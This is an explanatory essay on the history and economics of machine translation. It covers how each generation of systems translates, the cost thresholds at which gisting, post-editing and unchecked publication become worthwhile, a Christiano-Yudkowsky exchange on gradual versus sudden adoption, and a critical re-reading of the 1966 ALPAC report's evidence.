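# Machine translation: how quality improved and when it became useful

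## Machine translation and the question of when it became useful

Machine translation is the translation of text from one human language to another by a computer. Researchers proposed it in the late 1940s, soon after the first electronic computers were built. It has since gone through four generations of systems: rule-based, statistical, neural and, most recently, large language models. Translators, companies, governments and the general public all use it now. It is harder to say when it became useful, because people have wanted different things from it. A chemist can use a poor translation to decide whether a Russian article is worth reading, but a publisher can't use one for a medicine leaflet.

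### How each generation translates a sentence

The Spanish sentence "Qué hambre tengo yo" means, word for word, "what hunger have I", but an English speaker would say "I am so hungry". Even in these four words, Spanish uses a noun where English uses an adjective, and the verbs and word order differ.

A rule-based system works from dictionaries and grammar rules that people have written. Hutchins (1978), in *Machine Translation and Machine-Aided Translation*, sets out the usual steps. Given the sentence "qué hambre tengo yo", for example, the program looks up each word, splitting off endings where necessary, and finds that "tengo" is the first person singular of "have". It then parses the sentence, working out that "yo" is the subject and "hambre" the object. Transfer rules replace the Spanish words and structures with English ones, and somebody must have written a rule that changes having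 hunger to being hungry. The last step, synthesis, orders the English words and gives them their proper forms, so that "be" becomes "am" after "I". Without the rule about hunger, the output would be something like "what hunger have I".

The program in the first public demonstration, in 1954, had so few rules that a reader can follow them by eye. Hutchins explains in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that the Russian stem "ugl-" can mean either "angle" or "coal", and the program used the ending to choose between them, translating "ugla" as "angle" and "uglya" as "coal". To turn "gyeneral mayor" into "major general", the dictionary attached the number 110 to the second word. When the program reached a 110, it went back to look for a 21, and if it found one, it printed the two words in reverse order. Rules like these handle the cases their writers thought of, but other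 cases need knowledge that is not in the grammar. For example, if a passage says that terrorists murdered some women and then "They were buried three days later", a French translator has to choose between a masculine and a feminine "they", and can choose correctly only by knowing that the dead get buried.

Statistical systems learn from existing human translations. The main type, phrase-based, records how often short runs of Spanish words correspond to short runs of English words in a large collection of paired sentences. To translate a new sentence, the system splits it into runs that appear in the collection, perhaps "qué hambre" and "tengo yo", and tries many combinations of their English equivalents. In the simplest version, it picks the English candidate *e* that maximizes P(*s* | *e*) × P(*e*), where *s* is the Spanish sentence. The first factor measures how well the candidate matches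 the Spanish, and the second measures how likely the candidate is as English, regardless of the Spanish. If "what hunger have I" scores ten times higher on the first factor because it matches word for word, but "I am so hungry" scores a hundred times higher on the second, the product favors "I am so hungry" by ten to one. The system needs no handwritten rule about hunger to make this choice. But because it translates the pieces largely independently, a long sentence can come out as well-translated fragments that don't fit together.

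In a neural system, one trained network handles the whole sentence. *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) describes the version Google built. An encoder turns the Spanish words into a list of vectors (strings of numbers), each of which represents the words up to that point. A decoder produces the English one word at a time, giving more weight to the vectors that matter most for each word, a technique called "attention". For "hungry", most of the weight would presumably fall on "hambre". The phrase-based system's problem of joining the pieces largely goes away, since there are no separate pieces. Le and Schuster acknowledge that the system still dropped words, got proper names and rare terms wrong, and translated each sentence without regard to the paragraph around it.

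A large language model also generates its output word by word, but it can do other tasks besides translation. The user types an instruction to translate into English, adds the Spanish sentence, and the model continues the text with "I am so hungry". Language Log's *Machine translators vs. human translators* attributes the difference to training data, since a language model is trained on text of every kind from across the internet. The user can also supply the previous page, a list of preferred terms, or a note that the speaker is a sulky six-year-old. Some companies use these models to correct the output of an older neural system instead of translating from scratch.

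### A short chronology

- 1947–1949: Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation suggested translation by computer in a letter, and then in a memorandum to some 200 acquaintances. *The precursors and the pioneers* reproduces a word-for-word experiment from 1948 in which the French for "it is not surprising" became "v not is not/step astonish". The "v" marks a word left without a translation, and the slash is there because French "pas" can mean "not" or "step".
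- 1954: IBM and Georgetown University showed a Russian-English system in New York on January 7. It had 250 dictionary entries and six rules, and its sentences were mostly about organic chemistry. Leon Dostert of Georgetown forecast that translation by computer in important fields might be an accomplished fact in "five, perhaps three, years".
- 1966: ALPAC, a committee that US government agencies had set up, found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and American research funding shrank at once.
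- About 1990: Researchers at IBM published a purely statistical method. Wilks (1993), in *Corpora and Machine Translation*, thought it had done rather better after a few years than many sceptics had believed it could.
- 2006: Google opened a statistical service for Arabic and English. Och (2006), in *Statistical machine translation live*, noted that most of the best commercial systems were still rule-based, and advised against trying it on poetry.
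- 2016: Google moved Chinese-to-English translation to its neural system in September. In November it did the same for eight language pairs that made up more than 35% of its translation queries.
- 2020s: Large language models came into general use, and with them a way to translate that needed no dedicated translation system.

The 2016 entry marks the release of a product, but research had advanced earlier and more gradually. According to Le and Schuster, neural systems at first only matched phrase-based ones on modest-sized public test sets. By 2015 they were good enough that Google's system, for the first time, did no better than the academic entries at WMT, the field's yearly competition, the researcher Kyunghyun Cho told Communications of the ACM.

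### Three uses that need different quality

Hutchins (2005), in *Current commercial machine translation systems and computer-based translation tools*, points out that users care about what they can do with the output and little about whether the system is statistical or rule-based. Three uses matter most here.

Gisting is reading raw machine translation, with no human correction, to learn roughly what a text says. Hutchins (2003) describes it as a by-product of systems meant for publishable translation. The output was too poor to publish, but some people found they could get what they needed from it and preferred it to nothing. *Good Applications for Crummy Machine Translation* (Church and Hovy, 1991) quotes a 1972–73 survey of scientists who used a Georgetown system at two nuclear research centers. They said that 21% of the text was unintelligible and that it took almost twice as long to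 read as ordinary English. Yet 96% had recommended the service to colleagues or would do so, and 87% preferred it to human translation if the human version took three times as long to arrive. The sample would not have included people who had tried the service and given up, so the 96% somewhat overstates satisfaction. Still, the translations were evidently good enough to be useful for some purposes.

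The second use is drafting for post-editing, in which a person corrects the raw output until it meets the required standard. The post-editor has to spend time on errors that a reader would skip over. Hutchins (2005) gives the example of "the investment of Argentina in the research of malaria", which anyone can understand but a post-editor would change to "Argentina's investment in malaria research". Church and Hovy describe a worse case from a Canadian government trial of a commercial system named Weidner. In a very long list of crop varieties, the system put a French article in front of every name. Somebody reading for the gist would hardly have noticed, but the post-editor had to delete the articles one at a time and fix the capital letters. When the trial ended, none of the translators wanted to keep using the system for the same texts. Practice has changed a good deal since then, and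 *Translation Analytics for Freelancers* (Balashov, Balashov and Koski, 2025) calls post-editing the industry's default way of working.

Unchecked publication means giving raw output to readers as the finished text. It is the most demanding of the three uses, since readers usually can't consult the original and nobody checks the text for errors such as a missing "not" before they see it. How often a bad sentence gets through matters more than the average quality of the sentences. In 2005 Hutchins could still write that companies using machine translation for documents of publishable quality always did some post-editing, though Canada's weather forecasts had been an exception for decades.

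The same output can serve more than one of these purposes. Ryan (1993) reports that for over 20 years the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division had used raw machine translations as they were, sent them for polishing or passed the text to a human translator, depending on what the reader needed and how well the reader knew the subject. Each job therefore has its own usefulness threshold, the quality at which using the machine becomes cheaper or better than the alternative. For gisting, the alternative is often no translation at all, so the threshold is low. A post-editor could instead translate from scratch, and a publisher could pay a professional.

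### Jumps in quality and jumps in use

Whether something "jumped" depends on the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden advances in the history of technology, defines a discontinuity as an advance far above what the earlier trend predicted, and measures its size by how many years early it came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The 200-unit rise equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large, and calls them "robust" only when the old trend was clear enough to show that the new point breaks from it. Judging robustness is subjective, as is choosing between a straight line and an exponential curve for the trend.

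Google's November 2016 announcement, *Found in translation*, uses the same unit, years of previous progress. It says the service was improving more in a single leap than in the previous ten years combined. Taken literally, that is at the border of a moderate discontinuity, because the time the leap took must be subtracted. Ten years' progress in one year, for example, counts as nine. The announcement gives no figures for the earlier years, so it can't show whether the leap was large enough.

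The choice of measure matters at least as much as the arithmetic. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists eight things one could track for the cotton gin, including the cotton a worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning it and the number of gins in existence. A jump in one measure may not show up in another. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they made explosives more cost-effective, though the evidence was weak. Across its case studies, 13 of the 16 measures of a single product feature, such as the height of buildings, contained a discontinuity of ten years or more, compared with only two of the six measures that came closer to a product's actual purpose. AI Impacts picked cases that looked promising and the numbers are small, so this only hints that a measurable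 feature may improve suddenly without a similar jump in what people want from the product.

For machine translation, the corresponding distinction is between quality and use. An automatic score such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a machine's output shares with a human translation, can jump without attracting any new users if readers were already content or if translators still find the output not worth correcting. Use can also jump while quality improves slowly, either because quality has passed some threshold or for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a free website or a phone app. New services pose a further problem because their user counts start from zero, and by the arithmetic above, any first step from zero is infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets such cases aside as common and uninteresting.

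### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that use jumped when quality crossed a threshold around 2016. On this view, decades of improvement made little practical difference while the output was below the threshold, and neural systems then raised it above the threshold for many jobs at about the same time. Infante's *When will AI transform the economy* gives a version of this reasoning, with a translation firm as the example. Below some minimum quality, the machine is no help. Above it, there is a long period in which people correct the output and the savings grow slowly. This switch to post-editing is gradual in Infante's model, and the sharp break comes later, when the output is close to perfect and the firm stops employing people to check it. If the hypothesis is right, records should show use growing faster soon after neural systems arrived, with the change coming later for languages that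 got them later.

The other hypothesis is that use grew gradually, through post-editing and through readers who tolerated bad output. People did whatever the machine could not, so each improvement left them slightly less to do and brought in a few more jobs and users, but there was no date at which the machine took over. If so, growth should be visible well before 2016. Google Translate was already handling 1.5 billion queries a day in about 2015, when it was still phrase-based, according to Stevens in *Neural Network models and Google Translate*. But that total fits either hypothesis, because use could still have jumped afterwards. Telling them apart requires growth rates from before and after the neural systems arrived, measured separately for gisting, post-editing and unchecked publication, because use may have jumped in one and grown gradually in the others.

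## Cost models: how steady gains in quality could make use jump

Anyone who knows the cost of the machine, the translator and the reader's time can estimate how good machine translation must be to be worth using. ALPAC, the US committee of 1966, did this for gisting, and Infante does it for publishing. In both calculations, the machine can improve for years without changing what a sensible buyer does, and then a small further improvement changes it completely. Whether use jumps across a whole economy depends largely on how much translation jobs differ.

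### ALPAC's break-even formula

In an appendix to its report, National Academies Press' *Cost Estimates of Various Types of Translation*, the committee worked out what an agency would save by giving its analysts raw output instead of human translations. The saving in dollars per 1,000 words is

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

C_H is the cost of human translation and C_M the cost of machine translation, both per 1,000 words. T_H and T_M are the hours a reader needs to read 1,000 words of each. N is the number of readers, and W is the cost of an hour of a reader's time, including overheads. The agency saves on the translation only once, but every reader loses time on the bad English, so a large readership can use up the saving.

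For the human cost the committee took $21.60, the price of the Joint Publications Research Service, a government bureau that employed part-time specialists working at home. The machine cost $7.63, more than half of it for typing the Russian into the computer. An analyst's time cost $10 an hour. Readers needed 0.08 hours for 1,000 words of human translation and 0.16 for raw output. With these figures the formula becomes

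S = 21.60 − 7.63 − 10 × N × (0.16 − 0.08) = 13.97 − 0.80N

With one reader the agency saves $13.17. With 17 it saves 37 cents, and with 18 it loses 43 cents, so break-even lies between 17 and 18 readers. With 175 readers it loses $126.03. (The committee's printed table has a loss of $127.03 there, and a loss of $40.13 for 80 readers where the formula gives $50.03.)

The figure for 175 readers matters because one agency made 175 copies of about 90% of the documents it translated, and a single copy of the rest. The committee concluded that an imaginary agency needing 11 million words of Russian translated a year would lose $1,257,597 by using raw output for everything. The correct result is $1,247,697, but this doesn't affect the argument. A bigger problem is that the calculation treats every copy as a reader. The imaginary agency had 50 analysts who each read 1,000 words a day, which accounts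 for all 11 million words if each document has one reader. With one reader per document, raw output would have saved the agency about $145,000 a year.

Some of the inputs are rough too. A salary of $12,000 spread over 220 days is about $55 a day, not the committee's $60. The reading times are for 1,000 English words, but the costs are for 1,000 Russian words, which become about 1,350 English words in translation. Correcting both, and using unrounded reading times, moves the break-even point to between 13 and 14 readers. This change makes little difference if most documents have either one reader or 175.

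How would better machines have changed the result? Setting S to zero gives the break-even number of readers:

N = (C_H − C_M) / (W × (T_M − T_H))

Cheaper computing helps little, since even a free machine would have raised break-even to only 27 readers. Readability matters much more, because the break-even number of readers doubles each time the extra reading time halves. If raw output took 50% longer to read than a human translation, instead of twice as long, break-even would be about 35 readers. At 25% longer it would be about 70, and at just under 10% longer it would be 175. If raw output took no longer to read than a human translation (T_M = T_H), the agency would save $13.97 per 1,000 words however many people read them.

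Suppose the agency that made either one copy or 175 of each document had one reader per copy. At first, raw output is worthwhile only for the single-copy documents, about a tenth of the total. Readability then improves for years without any change in use. When the extra reading time falls below 10%, raw output becomes worthwhile for the other nine-tenths as well. Steady progress produces this jump only because so many documents have the same number of readers. If readerships had ranged evenly from one to 175, documents would have switched to raw output a few at a time.

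The formula counts only the cost of the reader's time and has no term for misunderstandings. ALPAC's doubts about raw output also went beyond money. It called such output "regressive and unkind to readers" unless it brought a worthwhile saving. For published text, the calculation has to include errors as well.

### A firm that translates books

Infante imagines a firm that translates non-fiction books of 5,000 sentences in one of three ways. A translator can work by hand, which takes 300 hours at $60 an hour, or $18,000 a book. A post-editor can spend 100 hours, or $6,000, comparing the machine's version with the original, and then redo whatever is wrong. Or the firm can publish the machine's version unchecked and lose $50 of future business for each wrong sentence, a figure Infante admits is arbitrary. Running the machine costs almost nothing.

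Let *a* be the share of sentences the machine gets right. Infante gives no price for redoing a sentence, but a natural choice is the average cost of translating one by hand, which is $18,000 / 5,000 = $3.60. The costs per book are then:

- By hand: $18,000
- Post-editing: 6,000 + 3.60 × 5,000 × (1 − *a*) = 24,000 − 18,000*a*
- Unchecked: 50 × 5,000 × (1 − *a*) = 250,000 × (1 − *a*)

Post-editing becomes cheaper than translating by hand when *a* passes one third. In Infante's chart this happens at a little over 35%, so the price used there must be close to $3.60. Unchecked output becomes cheaper than post-editing at about 97.4%, when about 129 of the 5,000 sentences are still wrong.

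| Sentences right | By hand | Post-editing | Unchecked | Hours of human work under the cheapest method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $18,000 | $20,400 | $200,000 | 300 |
| 50% | $18,000 | $15,000 | $125,000 | 250 |
| 90% | $18,000 | $7,800 | $25,000 | 130 |
| 97% | $18,000 | $6,540 | $7,500 | 109 |
| 98% | $18,000 | $6,360 | $5,000 | 0 |
| 99% | $18,000 | $6,180 | $2,500 | 0 |

At the 97.4% switch, both methods cost about $6,466, so the firm's total cost doesn't jump, but human work drops from 108 hours a book to none. The firm stops paying an editor and loses about the same amount in business instead. Further progress also becomes more valuable to the firm. Each extra percentage point of accuracy saves $180 a book before the switch and $2,500 after it.

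At the one-third switch, by contrast, the firm goes from machine-translating none of its books to machine-translating all of them, but it saves nothing at that point because a book still takes 300 hours. The number of machine-translated words would therefore jump at one third and stay the same at 97.4%, since every book already goes through the machine by then. Translators' hours would change sharply only at 97.4%.

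The number of jobs also depends on how many books are translated. At 90% accuracy a book takes 130 hours instead of 300, so the firm would need to translate 2.3 times as many books to keep the same number of people busy. Infante thinks this could happen where many authors would like a translation but can't quite afford one, and points out that demand for programmers grew sharply after compilers made each of them far more productive. Employment could therefore rise during the long post-editing period, then collapse past the last threshold, when extra demand no longer helps translators because each book needs none of their time.

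### Jobs with different error costs

The 97.4% figure depends heavily on the assumed cost of $50 per error, which is arbitrary. If an error costs $500, perhaps because the book is a legal handbook, unchecked output is cheapest only once about 99.8% of sentences are correct, which leaves 12 wrong sentences in the book. If an error costs $5, unchecked output is cheapest once 28% of sentences are correct, and the firm never post-edits, because correcting the text would cost more than the mistakes do. If an error costs *c* dollars, with *c* above 5.40, the firm stops checking once the share of wrong sentences falls below 1.2 / (*c* − 3.6).

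An economy contains jobs of all these kinds, and each becomes worth sending out unchecked at a different level of accuracy. Suppose that error costs run from $10 to $1,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale so that as many jobs lie between $10 and $100 as between $100 and $1,000, and that everything else is as in Infante's book. At 80% accuracy, no job goes out unchecked. The share is about 10% at 90% accuracy, 22% at 95%, 55% at 99% and 89% at 99.8%. Each time the error rate halves, roughly another 15% of the jobs go out unchecked. Because firms would make this switch at different levels of accuracy, national statistics would show a gradual change even though each firm switched abruptly. Infante's own version, which also varies the cost of checking, gives much the same result. Post-editing or unchecked output replaces purely human work in the last tasks at around 98% accuracy, after which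 unchecked output spreads with "each additional 9 of reliability".

A wide spread of jobs doesn't guarantee gradual change. If a new kind of system raised accuracy from 90% to 98% in a single year, the unchecked share in this example would rise from a tenth to 40%. Jobs may also be more alike than the example assumes. If error costs ranged only from $45 to $55, all of the jobs would switch between 97.1% and 97.7% accuracy, so a small gain in quality would again cause a jump in use. A jump in total use therefore requires either a jump in quality or a large group of similar jobs near the same threshold.

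### When every sentence has to be right

Infante adds up the cost of errors one sentence at a time. But some readers need a whole page to be right, and for them the errors compound. If a machine gets each sentence right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a 20-sentence page is flawless with probability *p* to the power of 20. That is about 1% at 80% sentence accuracy, 12% at 90%, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. For a person who can only use flawless pages, the four-point gain from 95% to 99% takes the machine from failing most of the time to usually working.

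The assumption of independence is doubtful because errors cluster. A system that gets a technical term wrong will often get it wrong each time the term comes up. The Weidner system, for example, repeated one mistake throughout its list of crop varieties. Clustering leaves more pages free of errors. Suppose that three-quarters of the pages are easy, with 99% of their sentences right, and the rest are hard, with 83% right. The average is still 95%, but 62% of pages are now flawless, compared with 36% under independence. The jump between 95% and 99% is therefore smaller, because many pages were already flawless at 95%. Clustering also makes it worthwhile to identify the easy pages in advance.

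*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) applies the same multiplication to work in general. In its model, a firm can let AI do several steps in a row and have a person check only the final result. If the result is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain, so the expected checking time is the time for one check divided by the product of the steps' success probabilities. A longer chain fails more often but needs fewer checks. In an example with an easy step and a hard one, where AI quality runs from 0 to 1, the firm uses no AI below 0.5, uses it for only the easy step between 0.5 and about 0.92, and uses it for both steps above that. Cost falls smoothly within each arrangement, but the return to further improvement jumps whenever the best arrangement changes, much as it does at Infante's 97.4%.

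In Demirer and colleagues' model, unlike Infante's, workers' time is the only cost at this stage, so total hours can't suddenly drop while total cost stays level. At 0.92 the worker stops doing the hard step by hand but spends about as much extra time checking failed attempts. In Infante's model, hours drop to zero because the firm bears the cost of mistakes as lost customers instead of labor. Whether better translation causes a sudden drop in employment therefore depends partly on who bears the cost of errors. Demirer and colleagues also assume that steps fail independently, which is no safer an assumption for a chain of office tasks than for a page of sentences.

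### Other assumptions behind the thresholds

Infante lists several simplifications: real errors vary in seriousness, their costs may not simply add up, and human translators also make and miss mistakes. Some evidence exists on three of the assumptions, which matter more for the lower threshold than for the upper one.

The first assumption is that a sentence is either right or has to be redone. In *DivEMT*, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) had 18 professional translators work from English into six languages, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting machine output. With Google Translate, about 25% of sentences needed no change in Dutch and Italian, and about 3% in Ukrainian and Vietnamese. By Infante's arithmetic, editing should have been slower than translating from scratch in all four languages. It was faster in all four, by 32% in Vietnamese and as much as 119% in Dutch, probably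 because most of the flawed sentences needed only a small repair. If checking takes a third of the time of translation, as Infante assumes, these speeds imply that fixing a flawed sentence costs between about 60 cents and $1.60, not the $3.60 it would cost to redo it. At anything under $2.40, post-editing is cheaper than translating from scratch even if no sentence is perfect, and the lower threshold disappears. The threshold returns only when the output is so bad that the editor has to read a sentence, give up on it and start again. The value of post-editing therefore depends less on the share of perfect sentences than on how much repair the others need, which can improve in small steps.

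Editors miss some errors, which works in the other direction. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026) had two groups correct French machine translations of research abstracts on language technology. The versions by specialists in the subject differed significantly from those by a group of translators, linguists and students, particularly in terminological accuracy and fluency, so the result evidently depends on what the editor knows. Suppose, for illustration, that an editor misses a fifth of the errors, each missed error still costs $50, and a translator working by hand makes none. Post-editing then pays only from about 81% accuracy, and unchecked output is cheapest from 96.8%. The 81% is surely too high, since many missed flaws are too slight to lose a customer and human translators also make errors. But the upper threshold has barely moved. At that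 accuracy, checking is expensive relative to the few errors left to find, and it is worse value still if the editor misses some of them.

The assumption that human translation is perfect is also wrong. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), a blind study of specialist texts, raters changed 37 of 150 segments machine-translated from German into English. If that counts as 75% accuracy, the system falls well inside Infante's post-editing range. But the raters also changed some of the professional translations, and from German into Italian they changed more human segments than machine ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. Requiring no changes is therefore stricter than the standard publishers get from human translators. By 2026, measuring quality on a single scale of accuracy had also become questionable. *Refined Assessment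 for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that the best systems were more accurate than the human reference translation but clearly less fluent, and that the two were about level overall. At that level of quality, a manufacturer could reasonably stop checking its machine-translated manuals, while a publisher of novels might still want a human translator.

A firm might also check only the doubtful sentences, an option neither model includes. If software could reliably pick out the fifth of a book most likely to contain errors, checking would take about 20 hours instead of 100, and human work would decline in stages instead of dropping to zero. This has proved difficult so far. *QE4PE* (2025) tested highlighting likely errors for professional post-editors and found that the highlights alone did not predict how long editing took. Two-thirds of the translators who had highlights were slower with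 them on biomedical texts, and the same proportion were faster on social media posts. These editors still had the whole text in front of them, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they skipped the unmarked parts.

Some human work may survive even when nobody reads the translations one by one. Infante compares the last threshold to driverless taxis, which became a different business once Waymo could remove the safety monitor from the car. A commenter on Infante's essay replied that people were still watching the cars remotely, with about one person for every 15 to 20 cars at the rival company Cruise in 2023. A translation firm might similarly keep a few people to check samples and handle complaints, so human hours would fall steeply but not quite to zero.

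### Christiano and Yudkowsky on use and revenue

Machine translation was a test case in a wider argument about whether AI will affect the world smoothly or suddenly. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as the leading gradualist, though he still gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, argued that smooth technical progress need not have smooth effects. His example was that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery of humans but far less than 10% of the impact on their environment.

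In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for nearer-term events on which their forecasts would differ. Christiano guessed that machine translation was worth something like $100 million a year and would grow "more like 2x/year than 10x/year" as the technology improved. Christiano stressed not knowing the real numbers, so the $100 million is best read as an illustration. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how growth would be spread over time. A hundredfold increase takes between six and seven years if value doubles each year, but two years if it grows tenfold each year. Christiano expected most of the total increase, measured on a log scale, to come in years when value less than tripled.

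Yudkowsky answered that large jumps in the adoption of machine translation were possible, but he was much less sure that anyone could keep competitors out and charge high prices. Google was already giving translation away without much obvious profit. He then asked whether Christiano expected the number of users, as well as revenue, to grow gradually. Christiano thought the value added by translation would grow gradually. He said that word counts depended more on the method of counting, and that user counts were even harder to define.

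The cost models support part of each position. In Infante's example, value to the firm rises continuously through both thresholds, as Christiano would expect, while the number of machine-translated books jumps at the first, as Yudkowsky's view allows. Revenue could fall when quality crosses the second threshold. A reader of Infante's essay suggested that the firm would soon go out of business, because customers who no longer needed editing would go straight to Google. Sales would then decline even though machine translation had become much more useful. Christiano's preference for measuring value rather than counting users is sensible in principle, but nobody directly observes the value of a free translation.

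### What the records should show

If use jumped because quality crossed a threshold around 2016, the share of text that organizations publish without checking should rise steeply within a few years of the first neural systems. Paid hours per word should drop sharply in the same jobs, while total costs, including business lost to errors, should change much less at first. For gisting, where the reader pays nothing, the number of users or words translated should start growing faster even if revenue doesn't. Such a jump requires either a leap in quality, which should appear in the quality scores, or a large group of similar jobs, in which case the new use should be concentrated in a few kinds of text.

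If use grew gradually, the time that post-editing saves should have grown a little each year, both before and after 2016. Organizations should have stopped checking their translations roughly in order of how much an error would cost them, with support pages and internal messages coming years before contracts and medicine leaflets. Canada's weather forecasts would be an early case in a long series.

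Total spending on translation would reveal only the second of Infante's two thresholds. At the first, the firm pays as much for post-editing as it did for work by hand, so its spending doesn't change. At the second, its spending falls almost to nothing, because it stops paying editors and the business it loses instead doesn't appear in a translation budget. Under the threshold hypothesis, translators could be busier than ever while post-editing spreads and then lose work quickly once customers stop checking. Healthy employment a few years after 2016 would therefore not rule out a later fall.

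## The 1966 ALPAC report and its evidence

The measurements in ALPAC's report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966), are more mixed than its verdict, which is remembered as a finding that machine translation was useless. Graduate students could answer most questions about a Russian article from raw machine output, and about half the translators in a small trial worked faster when correcting machine output than when translating. The verdict depended heavily on how ALPAC defined machine translation and on how cheap human translators were.

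### A definition that excluded editing

Three US agencies, the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, had funded machine translation research for about ten years when the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in April 1964 to advise them. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee, whose other members included linguists, a psychologist, a computer scientist and two former machine translation researchers. According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, these two had become disillusioned with the field's progress. The committee heard evidence from active machine translation researchers, but none of them were members.

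ALPAC accepted two reasons for a government to support such research. The work could be good science relevant to the funding agency's mission, or it could promise to save money, improve performance or meet an operational need. The committee decided that the agencies had mostly been paying for practical results, so it judged the field by those results.

ALPAC defined machine translation as going by algorithm from machine-readable text to useful text in another language, "without recourse to human translation or editing". By that definition, it said, nobody had yet machine-translated general scientific text or was about to. Its main evidence was that the people running the systems edited the output. In 1962, after eight years of work, Georgetown University's project tried to produce a useful translation and had to resort to post-editing, which made the process slightly slower and more expensive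 than ordinary human translation. The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio was running about 103,000 Russian words through its system each working day. It had a staff of 43, including post-editors, and supplied the corrected translations to Air Force readers. ALPAC counted this as a failure of machine translation too, and called it "human-aided machine translation".

The NAS-NRC draft that Pierce sent to the members in May 1965 already contains the definition and the conclusion, in almost the same words as the final report. The reading tests that ALPAC later cited in support come from a report dated eight weeks after the draft. The conclusion could still be right, but no result about post-editing could have changed it, because the definition excluded post-editing. The word "useful" in the definition left open whether raw output qualified, so ALPAC had to show that readers couldn't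 do much with it.

### How much readers understood

ALPAC printed four systems' translations of the same passages on space biology. One system wrote "meeth" for "mice". The Air Force's system produced "cages of different fabrics in culture", where the Russian author meant cells of different tissues. Other sentences are clumsy but clear enough, and it is hard to tell from such samples how much a specialist would learn from a whole article.

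Orr and Small (1967), in *Comprehensibility of Machine-aided Translations of Russian Scientific Documents*, tested how well readers understood machine translations. They took 37 complete articles in physics, earth sciences and electrical engineering, about 20,000 words in each field, and obtained three versions of each article: a careful human translation, the Air Force's raw machine output, and the same output after post-editing. The readers were 384 advanced graduate students, who answered multiple-choice questions in their own subject with the text in front of them. Each student read a third of the articles in each version, and the versions rotated among groups so that practice and fatigue would affect all three equally.

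The table gives the results as changes from the human translation.

| Field and version | Correct answers | Time taken | Correct answers per 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | −9.5% | +27.3% | −29.0% |
| Physics, post-edited | −3.1% | +12.6% | −13.1% |
| Earth sciences, raw | −15.7% | +26.4% | −32.3% |
| Earth sciences, post-edited | −4.7% | +12.9% | −15.4% |
| Electrical engineering, raw | −17.1% | +14.9% | −27.0% |
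| Electrical engineering, post-edited | −3.7% | +4.0% | −6.5% |

ALPAC reported that physics readers were 10% less accurate and 21% slower with raw output (taking 27% more time), and that their "comprehension level" was 29% lower. For post-edited output, the corresponding losses were 3%, 11% and 13%. The comprehension level is the number of correct answers per ten minutes, so it combines accuracy and speed and is not a separate finding. A reader who is 10% less accurate and 21% slower gets 0.90 × 0.79 = 0.71 as many right answers in the same time. For earth sciences, ALPAC gave comprehension losses of 25% for raw output and 23% for post-edited output. These are probably mistakes, since ALPAC's own figures for accuracy and speed imply losses of about 34% and 15%, close to what Orr and Small published.

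The students answered 84% of the physics questions correctly from the human translation and 76% from the raw machine output. Some of those answers were guesses, and with four choices per question, correcting for this raises the relative loss from 9.5% to about 14%. Orr and Small don't report how students would have done without the text, so some right answers may have come from what they already knew. On the other hand, the test writer worked from the human translation, which probably made the questions harder for students reading the machine output. For example, one question asked how zinc crystals line up on a "substrate", but the word in the machine output was "sublayer". Typing errors in the Russian input also hurt the machine output, particularly in electrical engineering.

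Orr and Small thought raw output was "surprisingly good". They suggested finding out whether readers could be trained to use it, since post-editing was expensive and the students' scores on raw output were fairly high. ALPAC cited their numbers but described raw output much less favorably, as mostly decipherable, sometimes misleading or wrong, and slow and painful to read. The two descriptions are compatible, because a scientist who badly wanted to know what was in an article could have found out most of it, though the reading would have been somewhat irritating.

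### Carroll's rating experiment

The psychologist on the committee, John Carroll, wanted a standard way to measure the quality of any translation. *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (Carroll, 1966) used 144 sentences from a Russian book on cybernetics, each in three human and three machine translations. Eighteen Harvard science students who knew no Russian and 18 people who read Russian well rated the translations. No rater saw more than one translation of a sentence, and the sentences appeared in random order, without context.

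Raters first scored how intelligible each translated sentence was, from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (perfectly clear), and timed themselves with a stopwatch. They then read the Russian original, or a very careful English translation of it if they were students, and scored how much it added to what they had understood. A high second score meant that the translation had lost or distorted the meaning.

The students gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that the general idea became clear "only after considerable study". Machine-translated sentences took about twice as long to read and rate as human-translated ones. All three machine translations were significantly worse than all three human ones, though the scores for individual sentences overlapped. The translations came in almost the same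 order whether ranked by average intelligibility or by average loss of meaning.

A single sentence could do much better on one score than on the other. One machine-translated sentence, about how much automation was needed for "a right to call the given mechanism by an automatic device", got only 5.33 for intelligibility, but the students said that the careful translation added nothing to what they had understood. Another source sentence meant that by no means every machine can be called an automaton. The published human translation was "each machine is far from being called an automaton", which the students found very clear, at 8.33, until they saw what it should have said. One machine translation, "by far not every machine is called automatic machine", was more awkward but closer in meaning. Only three students rated each version, so the scores are rough, but they show how readers can get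 the gist from awkward English and be misled by smooth English.

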